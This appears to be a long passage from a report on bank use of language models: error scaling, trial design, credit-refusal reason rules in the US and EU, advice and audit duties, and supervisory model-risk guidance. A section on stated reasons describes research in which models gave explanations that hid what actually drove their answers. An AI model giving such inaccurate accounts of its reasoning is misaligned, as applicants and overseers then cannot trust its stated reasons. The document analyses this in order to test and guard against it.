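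A model also repeats its errors. Suppose 50 analysts check 5,000 covenants a year, 100 each. If one analyst doubles half-year earnings, that mistake can affect at most 100 files. A model that does the same could make the mistake on every file that has interim accounts. Even if the model and the analysts made the same number of errors, the model's would produce false breaches every quarter for the same kind of borrower, such as companies that earn most of their money in the second half of the year.

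A mistake that a model repeats is easier to fix, though, than 50 analysts' different bad habits. Once someone notices it, the bank can correct it everywhere and search its records for every affected borrower. This works only if the bank keeps the model's inputs and workings, and it doesn't help the borrowers who lost their credit in the meantime.

The scale at which a model is used matters most when its errors influence customers' choices. *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026) reports an experiment in which people chose between two virtual index funds, one of which was strictly better. A chatbot that promoted the better fund raised the share of people who chose it by more than 20 percentage points. When the chatbot promoted the worse fund, that share fell by almost 30 points. The chatbot was just as persuasive when people knew that it was provided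 by a bank with an interest in the sale. Human advisers who were paid to promote a fund were significantly less persuasive. If a chatbot gave bad advice as often as a human adviser, it would therefore do more harm, because more customers would follow the advice.

Someone also has to answer for the error. An analyst can explain a wrong ratio, and the bank can retrain or reassign them. When a model gets the ratio wrong, whoever chose the model, set the rules for using it or signed the memo must explain the error. Lu argues that accountability belongs to the whole decision system, so banks should define who may override the algorithm and review how the overrides turn out. Naming a reviewer in the file achieves little if the reviewer had two minutes to look at it.

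### Which comparison to make

A bank should test a supervised tool by comparing people who use it with similar people who don't. The model's accuracy alone doesn't show whether it helps, because a model that makes more errors than an analyst can still be useful if those errors are easy to spot, and a more accurate one can do harm if reviewers stop checking its work. Both groups should handle the same files with the same deadline, and the bank should count the errors that remain, the time spent and the correct answers that reviewers changed to wrong ones.

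Field studies often don't test all three of people alone, AI alone and people using AI. *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (Yang, Bauer and colleagues, 2025) compared advice from AI alone with advice from bankers using AI, in work with a large European savings bank. This shows what the banker adds, but measuring what the AI adds would also require a group of bankers working without it. Su et al. (2025), in *Humans + AI in Commercial Banking*, registered a trial at a commercial bank that compares loan officers alone, the AI alone and loan officers using the AI.

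Such a trial needs many files because errors are rare. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the error rate from 3% to 2%, a bank would need about 3,800 files in each group. Planting errors in the model's output would reduce that number, but reviewers who see more errors than usual may become more alert, so the result would probably overstate the share they catch in normal work.

A fair test of a tool that runs without human supervision compares the model and its automatic checks with the whole process they replace. That process often includes a second analyst, so matching one analyst is not enough. The comparison should measure expected loss instead of accuracy, use cases too recent to be in the model's training data, and count errors that affect many borrowers at once.

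The bank should also compare the unsupervised model with the supervised version. Suppose the analyst and the model each err in 3% of covenant checks, but an analyst who checks the model's work lets through only 1%. The model matches the analyst, yet removing the reviewer would triple the number of wrong verdicts. With uncaught errors at $10,000 and review at $40 a file, as in the last section, the reviewer saves $160 a file. In Dreyfuss and Hoong's experiment, by contrast, the AI would have done better without the person. The bank can't tell which case applies from the model's score or the analysts' reputation, so it has to test the analyst alone, the model alone, and the model with a reviewer on its own files.

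## Duties attached to the decision itself

A bank could break the law by using a model and a reviewer together, even if a trial on its own files showed that they give fewer wrong verdicts than an analyst alone. This is because some duties concern things that an error rate doesn't measure, such as the reasons a lender gives to someone it turns down. These duties apply whatever tool the firm uses, and they differ a lot between refusing credit, giving investment advice and publishing accounts.

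### Reasons for a refusal in the United States

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits lenders from discriminating by race, sex and other characteristics, and entitles rejected applicants to know why. Under Regulation B, which implements the Act, a lender has 30 days after a consumer's application is complete to notify the applicant of its decision. The official commentary, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB)'s *Comment for 1002.9*, states that the reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The lender may not leave out a principal reason, but it doesn't have to explain how a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is enough as a reason.

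Suppose a model refuses an applicant because of their debts, and the applicant would have defaulted. If the refusal letter gives income as the reason, the letter is unlawful. A benchmark would still score the decision as correct, so accuracy alone can't satisfy the duty to state the actual reasons for a refusal.

Traditional credit scoring makes the reasons easy to find, because each factor earns points. The commentary accepts several ways of choosing them. One is to compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who only just passed, and another is to compare them with the average for all applicants. In this invented example, the pass mark is 200:

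| Factor | Applicant | Average, just passed | Average, all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 55 | 50 | 60 |
| Existing debt | 30 | 55 | 58 |
| Payment record | 60 | 62 | 75 |
| Time in job | 35 | 35 | 40 |
| Total | 180 | 202 | 233 |

Both methods rank existing debt first, with a gap of 25 or 28 points. The payment record is a trivial reason under one method (two points) and a substantial one under the other (15 points). The law allows that much variation between methods, but both lists of reasons come from numbers that produced the decision.

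A language model that reads an application and recommends a refusal does not assign points as a credit scorecard does. Regulation B treats any method other than a statistically sound scoring system as "judgmental", which probably includes such a model. For judgmental systems, the commentary requires the reasons for a refusal to relate to factors in the applicant's record that "the person making the decision" actually reviewed. If the model decides without human review, there is no such person, and an officer who reads only the model's memo may never have opened the record.

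Many lenders would combine the two methods. Under the commentary, the reasons must then come from the part of the process that the applicant failed. If an applicant passes the scorecard but the lender refuses them because of what a language model found in their bank statements, the letter must give reasons from the bank statements, even though the scorecard's reasons are easier to print.

The company with the 380 million loan has weaker rights. Regulation B covers business credit, but a lender may notify a large company orally and has to give its reasons in writing only if the company asks. Action a lender takes because of a default on an existing loan generally doesn't count as a refusal of credit, so a company the bank wrongly declared in breach at 4.13 would have to rely mainly on its contract.

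### What changed in 2025 and 2026

Two CFPB circulars applied these rules to algorithms. The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) took the position that a lender must give specific reasons even if its model is too complex to explain. The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2024) warned lenders that use AI not to tick reasons on the bureau's sample form that differ from the actual reasons for a decision. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both circulars as withdrawn on 12 May 2025.

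Withdrawing the circulars changed less than it might seem, because they interpreted a regulation that is still in force. The passages about factors "actually considered or scored" are in the commentary, and Regulation B's appendix of sample forms, as CustomsMobile reproduces it, also rules out ticking a listed reason that the lender did not use. The withdrawal removed an explicit statement that complexity is no defence, but such a defence would be hard to find in the remaining text.

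In April 2026 the CFPB amended Regulation B, with effect from 21 July. According to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, the rule removes the "effects test", under which a lending practice could be unlawful because of its unequal results even if the lender didn't intend them. It also narrows the ban on discouraging applicants and restricts special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups. None of these changes concerns the reasons for a refusal. The bureau now holds that the Act gives no basis for claims about unequal results, a position it had never taken before, according to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*. Two organisations sued over the rule in October 2026, as Rouzer (2026) reported in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, so it may not last.

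For a lender that uses a language model, the rule makes the written reasons for a decision more important. If unequal results are no longer enough to support a federal claim, an applicant who suspects discrimination has to show that the lender treated people differently, and the stated reasons are the first evidence to look at.

States can also enforce the duty. In July 2025 the student lender Earnest settled with Massachusetts for $2.5 million. The state's Attorney General alleged that Earnest's refusal notices were inaccurate and not specific, and so violated the federal Act and Regulation B, and brought the claim under the state's consumer protection law. Earnest denied breaking any law and settled to avoid litigation, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Massachusetts AG reaches settlement with student loan company Earnest Operations LLC* (2025). The case involved an algorithm and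 human underwriters, not a language model, and no court ruled on the notices.

From 1 January 2027, a Colorado law will require banks to do more than give a reason for denying a loan. Crosman (2026), in *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*, reports that they will have to disclose their use of AI, show customers all the data the AI used to deny a loan, and let them correct mistakes. The state has adopted rules that extend to loan servicing and debt collection, according to PYMNTS's *Colorado's AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026).

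The right to see the data would help applicants catch errors that a truthful reason can hide. Suppose a model misreads an applicant's monthly income of $6,400 as $4,600, and the lender refuses the application because of it. A letter giving "income" as the reason satisfies Regulation B, because the lender did consider income. The applicant, who knows their income is a bit low, has no reason to suspect an error and would discover it only if the letter showed the $4,600 figure.

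To show all the data, a lender must know what the model used, which is harder with an agent that can search the web. The Fair Credit Reporting Act already requires lenders to disclose when a decision rests even partly on information from outside the application and their own files. PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) describes how an applicant's rights depend on where the lender got a rental history, and reports a Federal Reserve warning that rent and employment records can serve as proxies for unfair lending. A lender would have to log every page its agent opened or prevent it from searching the web.

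### European rules on automated credit decisions

The leading EU case is *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), decided by the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU). It concerned SCHUFA, a German company that calculates how likely people are to repay and sells the scores to banks. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits, with exceptions, decisions that seriously affect people and rest solely on automated processing. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a number and the banks decided. The court held that the score is itself an automated decision if the bank gives it "a determining role", the phrase used in the CJEU's press release, *The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) opposes two data processing practices* (2023).

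The ruling was about a probability score, and no one has yet established that it covers a memo from a language model, but its reasoning fits such a memo closely. If an officer approves whatever the memo recommends, the memo plays the determining role. Officers have more reason to follow a model as it becomes more accurate, and the loan specialists in Dreyfuss and Hoong's experiment mostly should have followed theirs. Higher accuracy could therefore bring a system within the prohibition, and the lender would need one of the exceptions, such as the customer's explicit consent, along with a right to human intervention.

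A second ruling concerned the explanation a customer is owed. An Austrian mobile operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. In the CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the court required the firm to describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" so that the customer can understand which personal data it used, and how. Handing over the algorithm is not enough. The court suggested telling people how far a change in their data would have changed the result. Dun & Bradstreet had also given the customer a result that differed from the one its profiling produced, and according to Mondaq's *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access*, it has to explain that discrepancy too.

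The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2023/2225* (2023), on consumer credit, applies whenever the assessment of a consumer "involves" automated processing of personal data, whereas the GDPR rule applies only when automation makes the decision. Having a model summarise bank statements would therefore probably be enough for the directive to apply. The consumer can demand a clear explanation, put their own case and ask the lender to review the decision. Member states had to apply these measures from 20 November 2026, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Published in OJ CCD II* (2023).

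Two other provisions in the directive matter for language models. Lenders may not use social networks as a source of outside information, which an agent with web access could easily do. And unless the consumer knowingly hid or falsified information, a lender may not cancel a loan or worsen its terms because the assessment was faulty, so the lender bears the losses from a model's wrong approvals.

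The EU's AI Act adds duties for the system itself. It classifies AI that evaluates people's creditworthiness as high-risk, which brings requirements for documentation, logging, human oversight and accuracy. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these rules from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Systems already in use by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Lenders that use language models tend to replace them often, and one that switched to a newer model in 2028 would probably struggle to argue that its system's design had not changed significantly.

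The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) leave many uses outside the high-risk category. The category covers only natural persons, so it excludes checking a company's compliance with a loan covenant. It also excludes systems that only set prices, detect financial fraud or monitor loans the bank has already made. The draft doesn't classify a model that summarises an applicant's papers for a loan officer, but it gives close analogies from public benefits. A tool that summarises medical reports is exempt if the case handler must review the reports before deciding. A chatbot that answers legal questions about a particular claim is high-risk because its answers influence the outcome. Systems that profile people can't use the exemption, and a summary of someone's spending habits might well count as profiling.

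### A plausible reason may not be the cause

If a lender asks a model why it refused an application and puts the answer in the refusal letter, the letter may give the wrong reason. The model has no record of the calculation that led to the refusal, so it writes a reason that fits the application and the decision, much like someone making an informed guess about a colleague's decision. Asking for the reasoning before the decision helps somewhat, because that text can influence the decision, but other influences may never appear in it.

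A language model can answer correctly and still give an inaccurate account of how it reached the answer. Anthropic's 2025 paper *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* traced the internal steps by which Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One path estimated the sum while another worked out its last digit, and together they gave the correct answer, 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the method children learn at school, adding 6 and 9 and carrying the one.

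*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* tested reasoning written before the answer. The researchers gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one option. When the hint changed a model's answer, the written reasoning mentioned the hint about 25% of the time for Claude and 39% for R1. In the other cases, the model argued for the hinted answer as if it had reached that answer without the hint.

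Both experiments used models that are now old, and the hints were artificial. Newer models may disclose more. But a credit application contains many potential hints, such as a postcode or a first name, and a model influenced by one can give an acceptable reason like debt or income instead. The letter would then conceal the discrimination that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act is meant to prevent.

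A lender can test a stated reason by changing the facts in the applicant's file and running the model again, much as the Court of Justice suggested. Suppose a model refuses an applicant in 20 runs out of 20 and gives existing debt as the reason. The lender halves the debt in the file, and the model still refuses in 19 of 20 runs. The lender then raises the time in the current job from eight months to five years, and the model refuses in only three. Time in the job was a principal reason, so a refusal letter that mentions only debt is wrong.

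Changing one fact at a time can miss reasons that are each sufficient for a refusal. If high debt and a short time in the job are two such reasons, correcting only one still leaves 20 refusals in 20 runs, so the test seems to show that neither matters. The lender therefore has to change facts in pairs as well. Ten facts give 10 single changes and 45 pairs, which at 20 runs each is 1,100 runs per refused applicant. At the 18 cents a question that Inkling 2 Small cost on Finance Agent, that is $198, though a credit file should cost much less to process.

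A cheaper design uses the language model only to copy income, debts and dates from the documents, and a scorecard or a fixed set of rules makes the decision. The reasons for the decision then come from the scorecard or rules, as they did before language models. The lender gives up whatever the model might have noticed beyond the scorecard and still has to catch copying errors like the $4,600.

Even a faithful explanation doesn't show that a decision was right. SmarterArticles' blog essay *The Hollow Explanation* (2026) describes German research that found applicants can't use the most popular methods for explaining statistical models to learn whether the decision about them was wrong.

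### Loan officers give poor reasons too

Supporters of deployment can reply that nobody holds people to this standard. People misreport their own reasons. Nisbett and Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977) reports that shoppers asked to pick the best of four identical pairs of stockings chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. None of them gave its position as a reason. A loan officer who refuses an applicant because of a bad mood may likewise write "insufficient income" and believe it. The Massachusetts allegations against Earnest included arbitrary assessments by human underwriters.

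Regulation B requires a loan officer to state the factors in the record that he or she reviewed, but apparently not to explain the psychology behind the decision. If that is enough for people, it seems unfair to require a model to give a causal account of its own workings.

Loan officers can also give unreliable reasons, so language models are not uniquely unexplainable. This is a weaker defence of sending a model's letters unchecked. Officers are at least partly accountable for their reasons, since a supervisor can question them and they can be liable for lying. A model's explanations can also be wrong in the same way across thousands of letters. A better argument for the model is that a lender can rerun it on altered files as often as it likes, whereas an officer would remember the applicant. A lender that does this testing, and keeps the exact version of the model so that it can repeat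 the tests, may end up with better reasons than its officers gave. If it instead copies the model's own explanation into the letter, the reasons may be as unreliable as an officer's, and there is no officer to question.

### Investment advice

An adviser's main duty is to a particular customer. In the United States, investment advisers are fiduciaries, who owe their clients care and loyalty. Since 2020, brokers who make recommendations to retail customers have had to follow the SEC's Regulation Best Interest. A broker must have a reasonable basis for believing that a recommendation is in that customer's best interest, must consider costs and reasonably available alternatives, and may not put the firm's interests ahead of the customer's.

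Suppose a model recommends and accurately describes an index fund that charges 0.80% a year when an equivalent fund charges 0.05%. If the index returns 6% a year before fees, $100,000 grows to about $276,000 in 20 years in the first fund and about $318,000 in the second. The model would score 100% on a test of facts about the fund it recommended, but the customer would be about $42,000 worse off. A test of advice has to include the customer's circumstances and the products the model didn't mention.

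American and European regulators have mostly applied their existing rules to generative AI. In June 2024, FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, told firms in Regulatory Notice 24-09 that its rules apply to the technology as to any other tool. Its 2026 oversight report highlighted the risks of AI agents, which may act beyond what the user intended and whose many steps can be hard to trace afterwards. The European Securities and Markets Authority stated in May 2024 that a firm's management remains responsible for decisions whether people or AI tools make them. European firms must also give retail clients a written statement of how the advice suits them. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority has said it does not plan special rules for AI and relies on existing ones, including a duty to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. The EU's draft guidelines on high-risk AI exclude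 tools that assess a product's suitability from the credit-scoring category.

If a model recommends a cheap fund and lists its costs and risks, a human adviser can check those grounds and adopt them, which gives the recommendation a reasonable basis whatever first prompted it. But what prompted the recommendation matters for the duty of loyalty. A chatbot whose instructions mention that the firm earns more from one fund may favour that fund and justify the choice by its long track record. Greubel and colleagues found that knowing the firm has an interest in the sale doesn't seem to protect customers. A firm can test for this bias by running the same customers through the system with and without the information about its earnings and comparing the recommendations.

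### Published accounts

Accuracy matters more in a listed company's accounts than in a refusal letter, because the accounts have to be right. But American law also regulates how the company prepares them. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, the chief executive and the finance chief must personally certify the accounts, and management must assess each year whether its internal control over financial reporting is effective. At larger companies, an outside auditor also gives an opinion on those controls.

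A control fails this assessment if it has a "material weakness", which means a reasonable possibility that the company won't prevent or detect a material error in time, even if no error has happened yet. Suppose a company uses a model to classify its leases, and in each quarter there is a 10% chance that a material error gets through. About 66% of companies with this control (0.9⁴) would go four quarters without a material error, but their record of accurate accounts would be no defence.

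Management has to show that a control works. If the control uses a language model, this means keeping the inputs, the output, the model version and evidence that a competent person reviewed the result. Showing that a control works is easy with ordinary accounting software, because auditors can test a program once and rely on it until someone changes it. A language model's answers can vary between runs, so auditors can rely much less on a single test.

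Auditors have a similar problem with evidence. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees auditors of companies listed in the United States, requires them to test the accuracy and completeness of information that the company produces, or the controls over it. This includes a summary of 400 contracts by the company's model, and the model's fluent account of how it wrote the summary is not a test. In 2024 the PCAOB also updated its standards for auditors who analyse electronic data with software, increasing the requirements for evaluating whether that data is reliable. Britain's Financial Reporting Council published guidance on AI in audits in June 2025 and reported that the six largest audit firms did not formally monitor how their automated tools affected audit quality.

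A model's false explanation does less damage in accounting than in a letter refusing credit. An auditor who doubts the model's classification of a lease can read the lease, but the letter is often the applicant's only evidence of why the lender refused. Accounting has a separate problem with timing. Management has to assess the controls in place at the end of the year, so if a company tests its model in June and lets the supplier update it in September, it has tested a control that it no longer uses.

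## What supervisors ask of institutions that use AI

Whatever a bank decides about a particular borrower, supervisors expect it to know which tools its staff rely on, test them and notice when they stop working. For fifteen years, the main American text on this was SR 11-7, guidance on "model risk" from the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. On 17 April 2026, the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced it with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which the Federal Reserve issued as SR 26-2.

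A footnote in SR 26-2 excludes generative AI. The guidance still matters for language models because banks' validation teams apply its ideas to their other models, and the OCC has since used those ideas as a starting point for AI.

### How the American guidance works

The agencies define a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn input data into quantitative estimates. The definition covers a formula that estimates a borrower's chance of default, but not simple arithmetic, such as dividing 380 by 100 in a spreadsheet, or rule-based software that doesn't rely on such theories.

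Model risk is the potential for financial harm from decisions based on a model's output. Part of this risk comes from the model itself and grows with its complexity, its assumptions and any weakness in its inputs. The rest depends on materiality, which combines exposure (how much business depends on the output) with purpose (what the bank uses the output for).

Suppose a bank uses a statistical model to estimate default risk on $40 billion of loans, and an exact copy of it to choose which customers get a marketing letter. The two are equally accurate, but the first is highly material because a large portfolio depends on it and supervisors care about the result. The bank might deem the second immaterial and do little more than list it and watch for changes in its use.

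The agencies also warn that "even a fundamentally sound model producing accurate outputs" can carry high risk if someone misuses it. Suppose a tool divides a borrower's debt of 300 million by its reported EBITDA of 70 million and gets 4.29, above a limit of 4.0. But the borrower's contract lets it add back 8 million of one-off closure costs to EBITDA, which lowers the ratio to 300 ÷ 78 = 3.85. The bank would be wrong to declare a breach, even though the tool's calculation was correct. SR 11-7, issued in 2011, also treated misuse as a main source of model risk.

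Validation, the assessment of whether a model performs as expected and where its limits are, has three parts:

- Conceptual soundness concerns the design. Validators examine the assumptions, the choice of data and the tests that the developers ran.
- Outcomes analysis compares the model's output with what really happened, such as predicted defaults with actual ones.
- Ongoing monitoring continues after approval, because customers, products and markets change.

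The agencies call for "effective challenge", which means criticism of the model by people with the relevant expertise, enough independence to be objective and enough standing to force a change. A junior analyst who spots a flaw but can't stop the launch does not provide effective challenge.

The agencies also want banks to consider risk across models, since several may share data or assumptions. A bank that used one language model for covenant checks, credit memos and summaries of bank statements would face this risk, because a fault in the model could affect all three. The same problem arises on a larger scale when ten lenders share a faulty tool.

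SR 26-2 is looser than SR 11-7. The 2011 text called for banks to review each model at least once a year, and the new one sets no interval. The agencies expect the new guidance to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They say they will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, though they may still act against breaches of law or unsafe practices that result from badly managed model risk. The OCC (2026) presented the change as part of its effort to reduce unnecessary burden.

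### The footnote on generative AI

The footnote excludes generative and agentic AI from the guidance because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". It says a bank's own risk management should determine the controls for any tool the guidance doesn't cover. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied the change, repeats the exclusion. It also announces that the agencies plan to seek public comment, through a request for information, on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI.

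As a result, the covenant check on the 380 million loan falls outside SR 26-2 whether the bank uses a spreadsheet, which does simple arithmetic, or a language model, which is generative AI. But the ratio may then become an input to a statistical model that grades the loan. SR 26-2 covers that model, and the agencies list input quality as a source of its risk. A validator who asked where the debt ratios came from would therefore have a reason to examine the language model.

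The boundary is also unclear in places. A bank could train a language model to read an application and output only a probability of default. The output is a quantitative estimate, like that of any credit model, but the technology is of a kind that generates text. The footnote doesn't specify whether the classification depends on the output or the technology.

Other documents still apply to language models. Tyche Consulting, which advises financial firms, points out that the agencies' 2023 guidance on managing outside suppliers still covers AI. In February 2026 the Treasury Department published an AI lexicon and an AI risk management framework for financial services, the first two of six planned resources, according to *New AI Risk Management Guides Can Help Community Banks* (Kuehner-Hebert, 2026).

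### The OCC's framework for examiners

The OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), issued on 4 November as Bulletin 2026-54, goes further with a framework for bank examiners. The OCC uses "super intelligence" because an executive order adopted it as the new name for what federal law calls artificial intelligence. The term doesn't imply machines cleverer than people, and even a simple rule-following program that starts payments can count. The agency used AI to help prepare the document, and a person reviewed and approved it.

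The OCC suggests classifying each use of AI by the potential consequences of failure, how much authority the bank has given the system to act, and the degree of human oversight, with less weight on technical sophistication. In its example, a simple agent that can start transactions may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps with internal drafting. Under this approach, examiners should not treat AI as a separate category of risk, and banks don't need a separate limit on how much AI risk they accept.

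Applied to one language model in three jobs, the approach might give this:

| Use | If the model errs | What it can do alone | Who checks | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarises a borrower's accounts for an analyst | The analyst reads a wrong figure | Nothing | The analyst, against the accounts | Low |
| Calculates the covenant ratio for a credit memo | The bank may declare a false breach | Propose a verdict | An analyst, before anyone acts | Medium |
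| Checks covenants and freezes credit lines | A healthy company loses its credit | Act on its own verdict | A manager, from a weekly list | High |

The labels in the last column are illustrative. The model has the same benchmark score in every row, so the score can't be used to tell the three apart.

The OCC's framework has sixteen components, including testing, and an illustrative method for sorting uses into risk tiers. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists factors that could affect a use's tier, including whether the bank can reverse the decision, how sensitive the data is, how well the result can be explained and which systems the agent can reach. The range, rigour, frequency and independence of testing may depend on how material the use is. Monitoring may cover rare events that could cause serious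 harm as well as average performance, whereas a benchmark percentage measures only average performance.

Morrison Foerster also describes two kinds of human control: a person "in the loop" approves an output before anyone uses it, while a person "on the loop" watches the system and has the authority and practical ability to intervene. The manager in the last row of the table has neither role, because the weekly list arrives after the company has been without credit for days.

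Counting oversight as a factor could let a bank move a use to a lower tier by adding a reviewer, even if nobody has measured how many errors that reviewer catches. In Shaw and Nave's experiment, people accepted 73% of an assistant's wrong answers. An examiner could ask for the results of a test with planted errors before giving credit for the reviewer.

The OCC's framework for examiners places no obligations on banks. The OCC doesn't even expect banks to use it to assess themselves, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026). But Schroeder (2026) notes in *US bank regulator issues first-ever AI guidance for examiners* that banks typically comply closely with such nonbinding guidance. A compliance officer who knows what is on the examiners' list will probably prepare for it.

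### State examiners

States supervise about 79% of American banks, according to *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026). Most of these banks are small, well below the $30 billion at which SR 26-2 becomes relevant. On 16 September 2026, the Conference of State Bank Supervisors published an AI framework for examiners, with questions to ask, documents to request and risk tiers. The framework also covers state-licensed firms that aren't banks, according to the release carried by Targeted News Service. These firms include many consumer and mortgage lenders, and SR 26-2 doesn't apply to them.

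The state regulators' guide covers generative AI, according to PYMNTS's *State Regulators Give Banks an AI Exam Playbook as Federal Gap Persists* (2026). By mid-November, state regulators were making AI part of routine supervision and telling banks how they expected them to document its use, according to PYMNTS's *State Financial Regulators Bring AI Into the Examination Process* (2026). A small state bank may therefore face more specific questions about its language model than the country's largest banks face under SR 26-2.

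### Britain, the European Union and Singapore

Britain has one set of principles for all models. The Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, published supervisory statement SS1/23 in 2023 and applied it from May 2024 to banks with permission to use their own models to calculate capital. Its definition of a model resembles the American one but allows qualitative output, so a written credit assessment can qualify. The statement does not exclude generative AI. A complex rule-based method that isn't a model may also warrant some of the same controls if it materially affects decisions.

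British banks rank their models by materiality and complexity, and a named senior manager is responsible for the whole framework. SS1/23 is more direct than SR 26-2 about purchased models. A bank should make sure that the supplier's validation meets the bank's own standards and analyse the model's performance using the bank's own outcomes. A supplier's leaderboard position would not meet either expectation.

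The European Banking Authority's guidelines on granting and monitoring loans have applied since 2021. Under them, lenders that use an automated model in credit decisions should understand its data, assumptions and limitations, be able to trace how it reached its output, and allow staff to override it. In November 2025 the authority reported finding no significant contradictions between EU banking law and the AI Act, whose duties for consumer credit scoring start in December 2027. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act requires banks to keep a register of technology suppliers and plan how to stop using the important ones, which would include the developer of a language model that a bank relies on.

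Singapore's draft guidelines address language models most directly. The Monetary Authority of Singapore published them in November 2025 for all financial institutions, and they explicitly cover generative AI and AI agents. Institutions would list their AI uses and assess each by its impact, complexity and how much they rely on it. They would then apply controls for data, fairness, explanation, human oversight, testing and changes to the model. Guidelines in Singapore aren't law, but the authority considers how well an institution follows them when it assesses that institution's risk.

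A bank that runs the same covenant agent in all three places and in the United States would need roughly the same evidence everywhere, since supervisors in each place ask what the tool is for and how well it performs for that purpose. If the bank lacked that evidence, a British supervisor could cite SS1/23, while an American one would have to argue that the bank's practice was unsafe or broke some other rule.

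### Useful room or a gap

Supporters of the American exclusion have a reasonable case. SR 11-7 suited models that a bank built itself and reviewed every year or so, whereas a developer may replace a language model several times a year. Even American Banker's critical commentary, *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, accepts that applying the old framework rigidly to language models was slowing careful deployment. In a speech quoted in Tandem's *What are the regulators saying about artificial intelligence (AI)* (2026), Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, argued that guidance "should not be a barrier" to new tools. She also favours lighter oversight of low-risk AI, as Campbell reported in *Bowman* (2026). That makes sense where errors are cheap, because fully validating a tool that sorts incoming post would cost more than its mistakes.

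The American Banker commentary objects to removing a framework without replacing it. Examiners will still ask how a bank tests its language model and who challenges the results, but the bank has no text setting out what answer would be enough. Tyche Consulting expects examiners to use their own judgement instead. The commentary also notes that the Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government for Congress, once concluded that SR 11-7 was a rule, despite its label. If guidance works like a rule in practice, omissions from it have practical effects too.

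Patrick Harker, a former president of the Philadelphia Fed, argues in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* (Harker, 2026) that examiners already have usable tools. State attorneys general disagree with the federal agencies and want Congress to move in the opposite direction, according to *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026).

The OCC's November framework narrows the gap for national banks by giving their examiners a list of things to look at, but it doesn't give them more power to act on what they find. Compliance Alliance's *OCC Acts to Improve Transparency and Consistency to Bank Enforcement* reports that the OCC will issue a "matter requiring attention", its formal demand that a bank fix something, only for practices that meet a listed standard, and must tailor it to financial risk. According to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank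 Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*, the Senate Banking Committee's top Democrat has cited the risks from AI in asking regulators to scrap recent policies that set a higher standard for such criticism.

If an agent misses 20 real breaches, it puts the bank's own money at risk, and an examiner has good grounds to object. If another agent wrongly declares 20 healthy companies in breach, the errors mostly hurt the companies. Under a standard built around financial risk to the bank, the examiner then has a much weaker case unless the errors broke a law. The gap in supervision seems most real for errors of this second kind. For internal drafting and document sorting, the latitude this standard leaves banks is useful and would do little harm.

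### Models that banks buy

Few banks build their own language models, so SR 26-2's advice on suppliers is relevant even though it doesn't formally apply. The agencies acknowledge that a supplier may keep its code, data and methods secret. They still expect the bank to learn what it can about the product's design, development data and performance, and to check for itself that the product is accurate and remains fit for purpose.

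A bank can learn little about the first two for a language model. It can't inspect the training text to see whether it contains the questions of a public benchmark, and nobody could explain from the design why the model doubled a half-year figure. The bank therefore has to rely almost entirely on testing the model's performance, which it can do with its own files.

The bank also changes what it buys by writing instructions, connecting databases and adding checks, and the agencies expect it to document and evaluate these changes. A published score measures the supplier's version, run in the benchmark maker's software. GPT-6 Astra ranked first on DeepFinance but 31st on Finance Agent, which suggests that little of its measured performance may carry over to the bank's version.

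Suppliers change their models too, and the effect can be hard to detect. Suppose an update raises an agent's error rate on covenant checks from 2% to 4%. The bank rechecks 200 files every quarter and investigates if it finds eight or more errors, a threshold that would cause a false alarm less than 5% of the time if the rate were still 2%. At 4%, each quarterly recheck would have only a 55% chance of reaching that threshold. The bank would do better to fix the model version in its contract and run a larger private test before accepting a new one.

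### A benchmark score in the validation file

Imagine that a bank wants to use an agent for covenant checks, and its supplier quotes 92% on FinanceReasoning's hard problems and 69% on Finance Agent. A validator who borrowed the structure of SR 26-2 could use those numbers in some parts of the file:

| Part of the file | What the published scores can add | What the bank has to supply |
|---|---|---|
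| Purpose and materiality | Nothing | Which loans the tool covers and what follows a wrong verdict |
| Conceptual soundness | Evidence that the model can do such calculations, and a comparison with rivals | Reasons to expect the right period, debt figure and definition of EBITDA |
| Outcomes analysis | Types of error to look for | The error rate on its own closed files |
| Monitoring | A hint that a new version is better or worse | Regular rechecks of recent cases |
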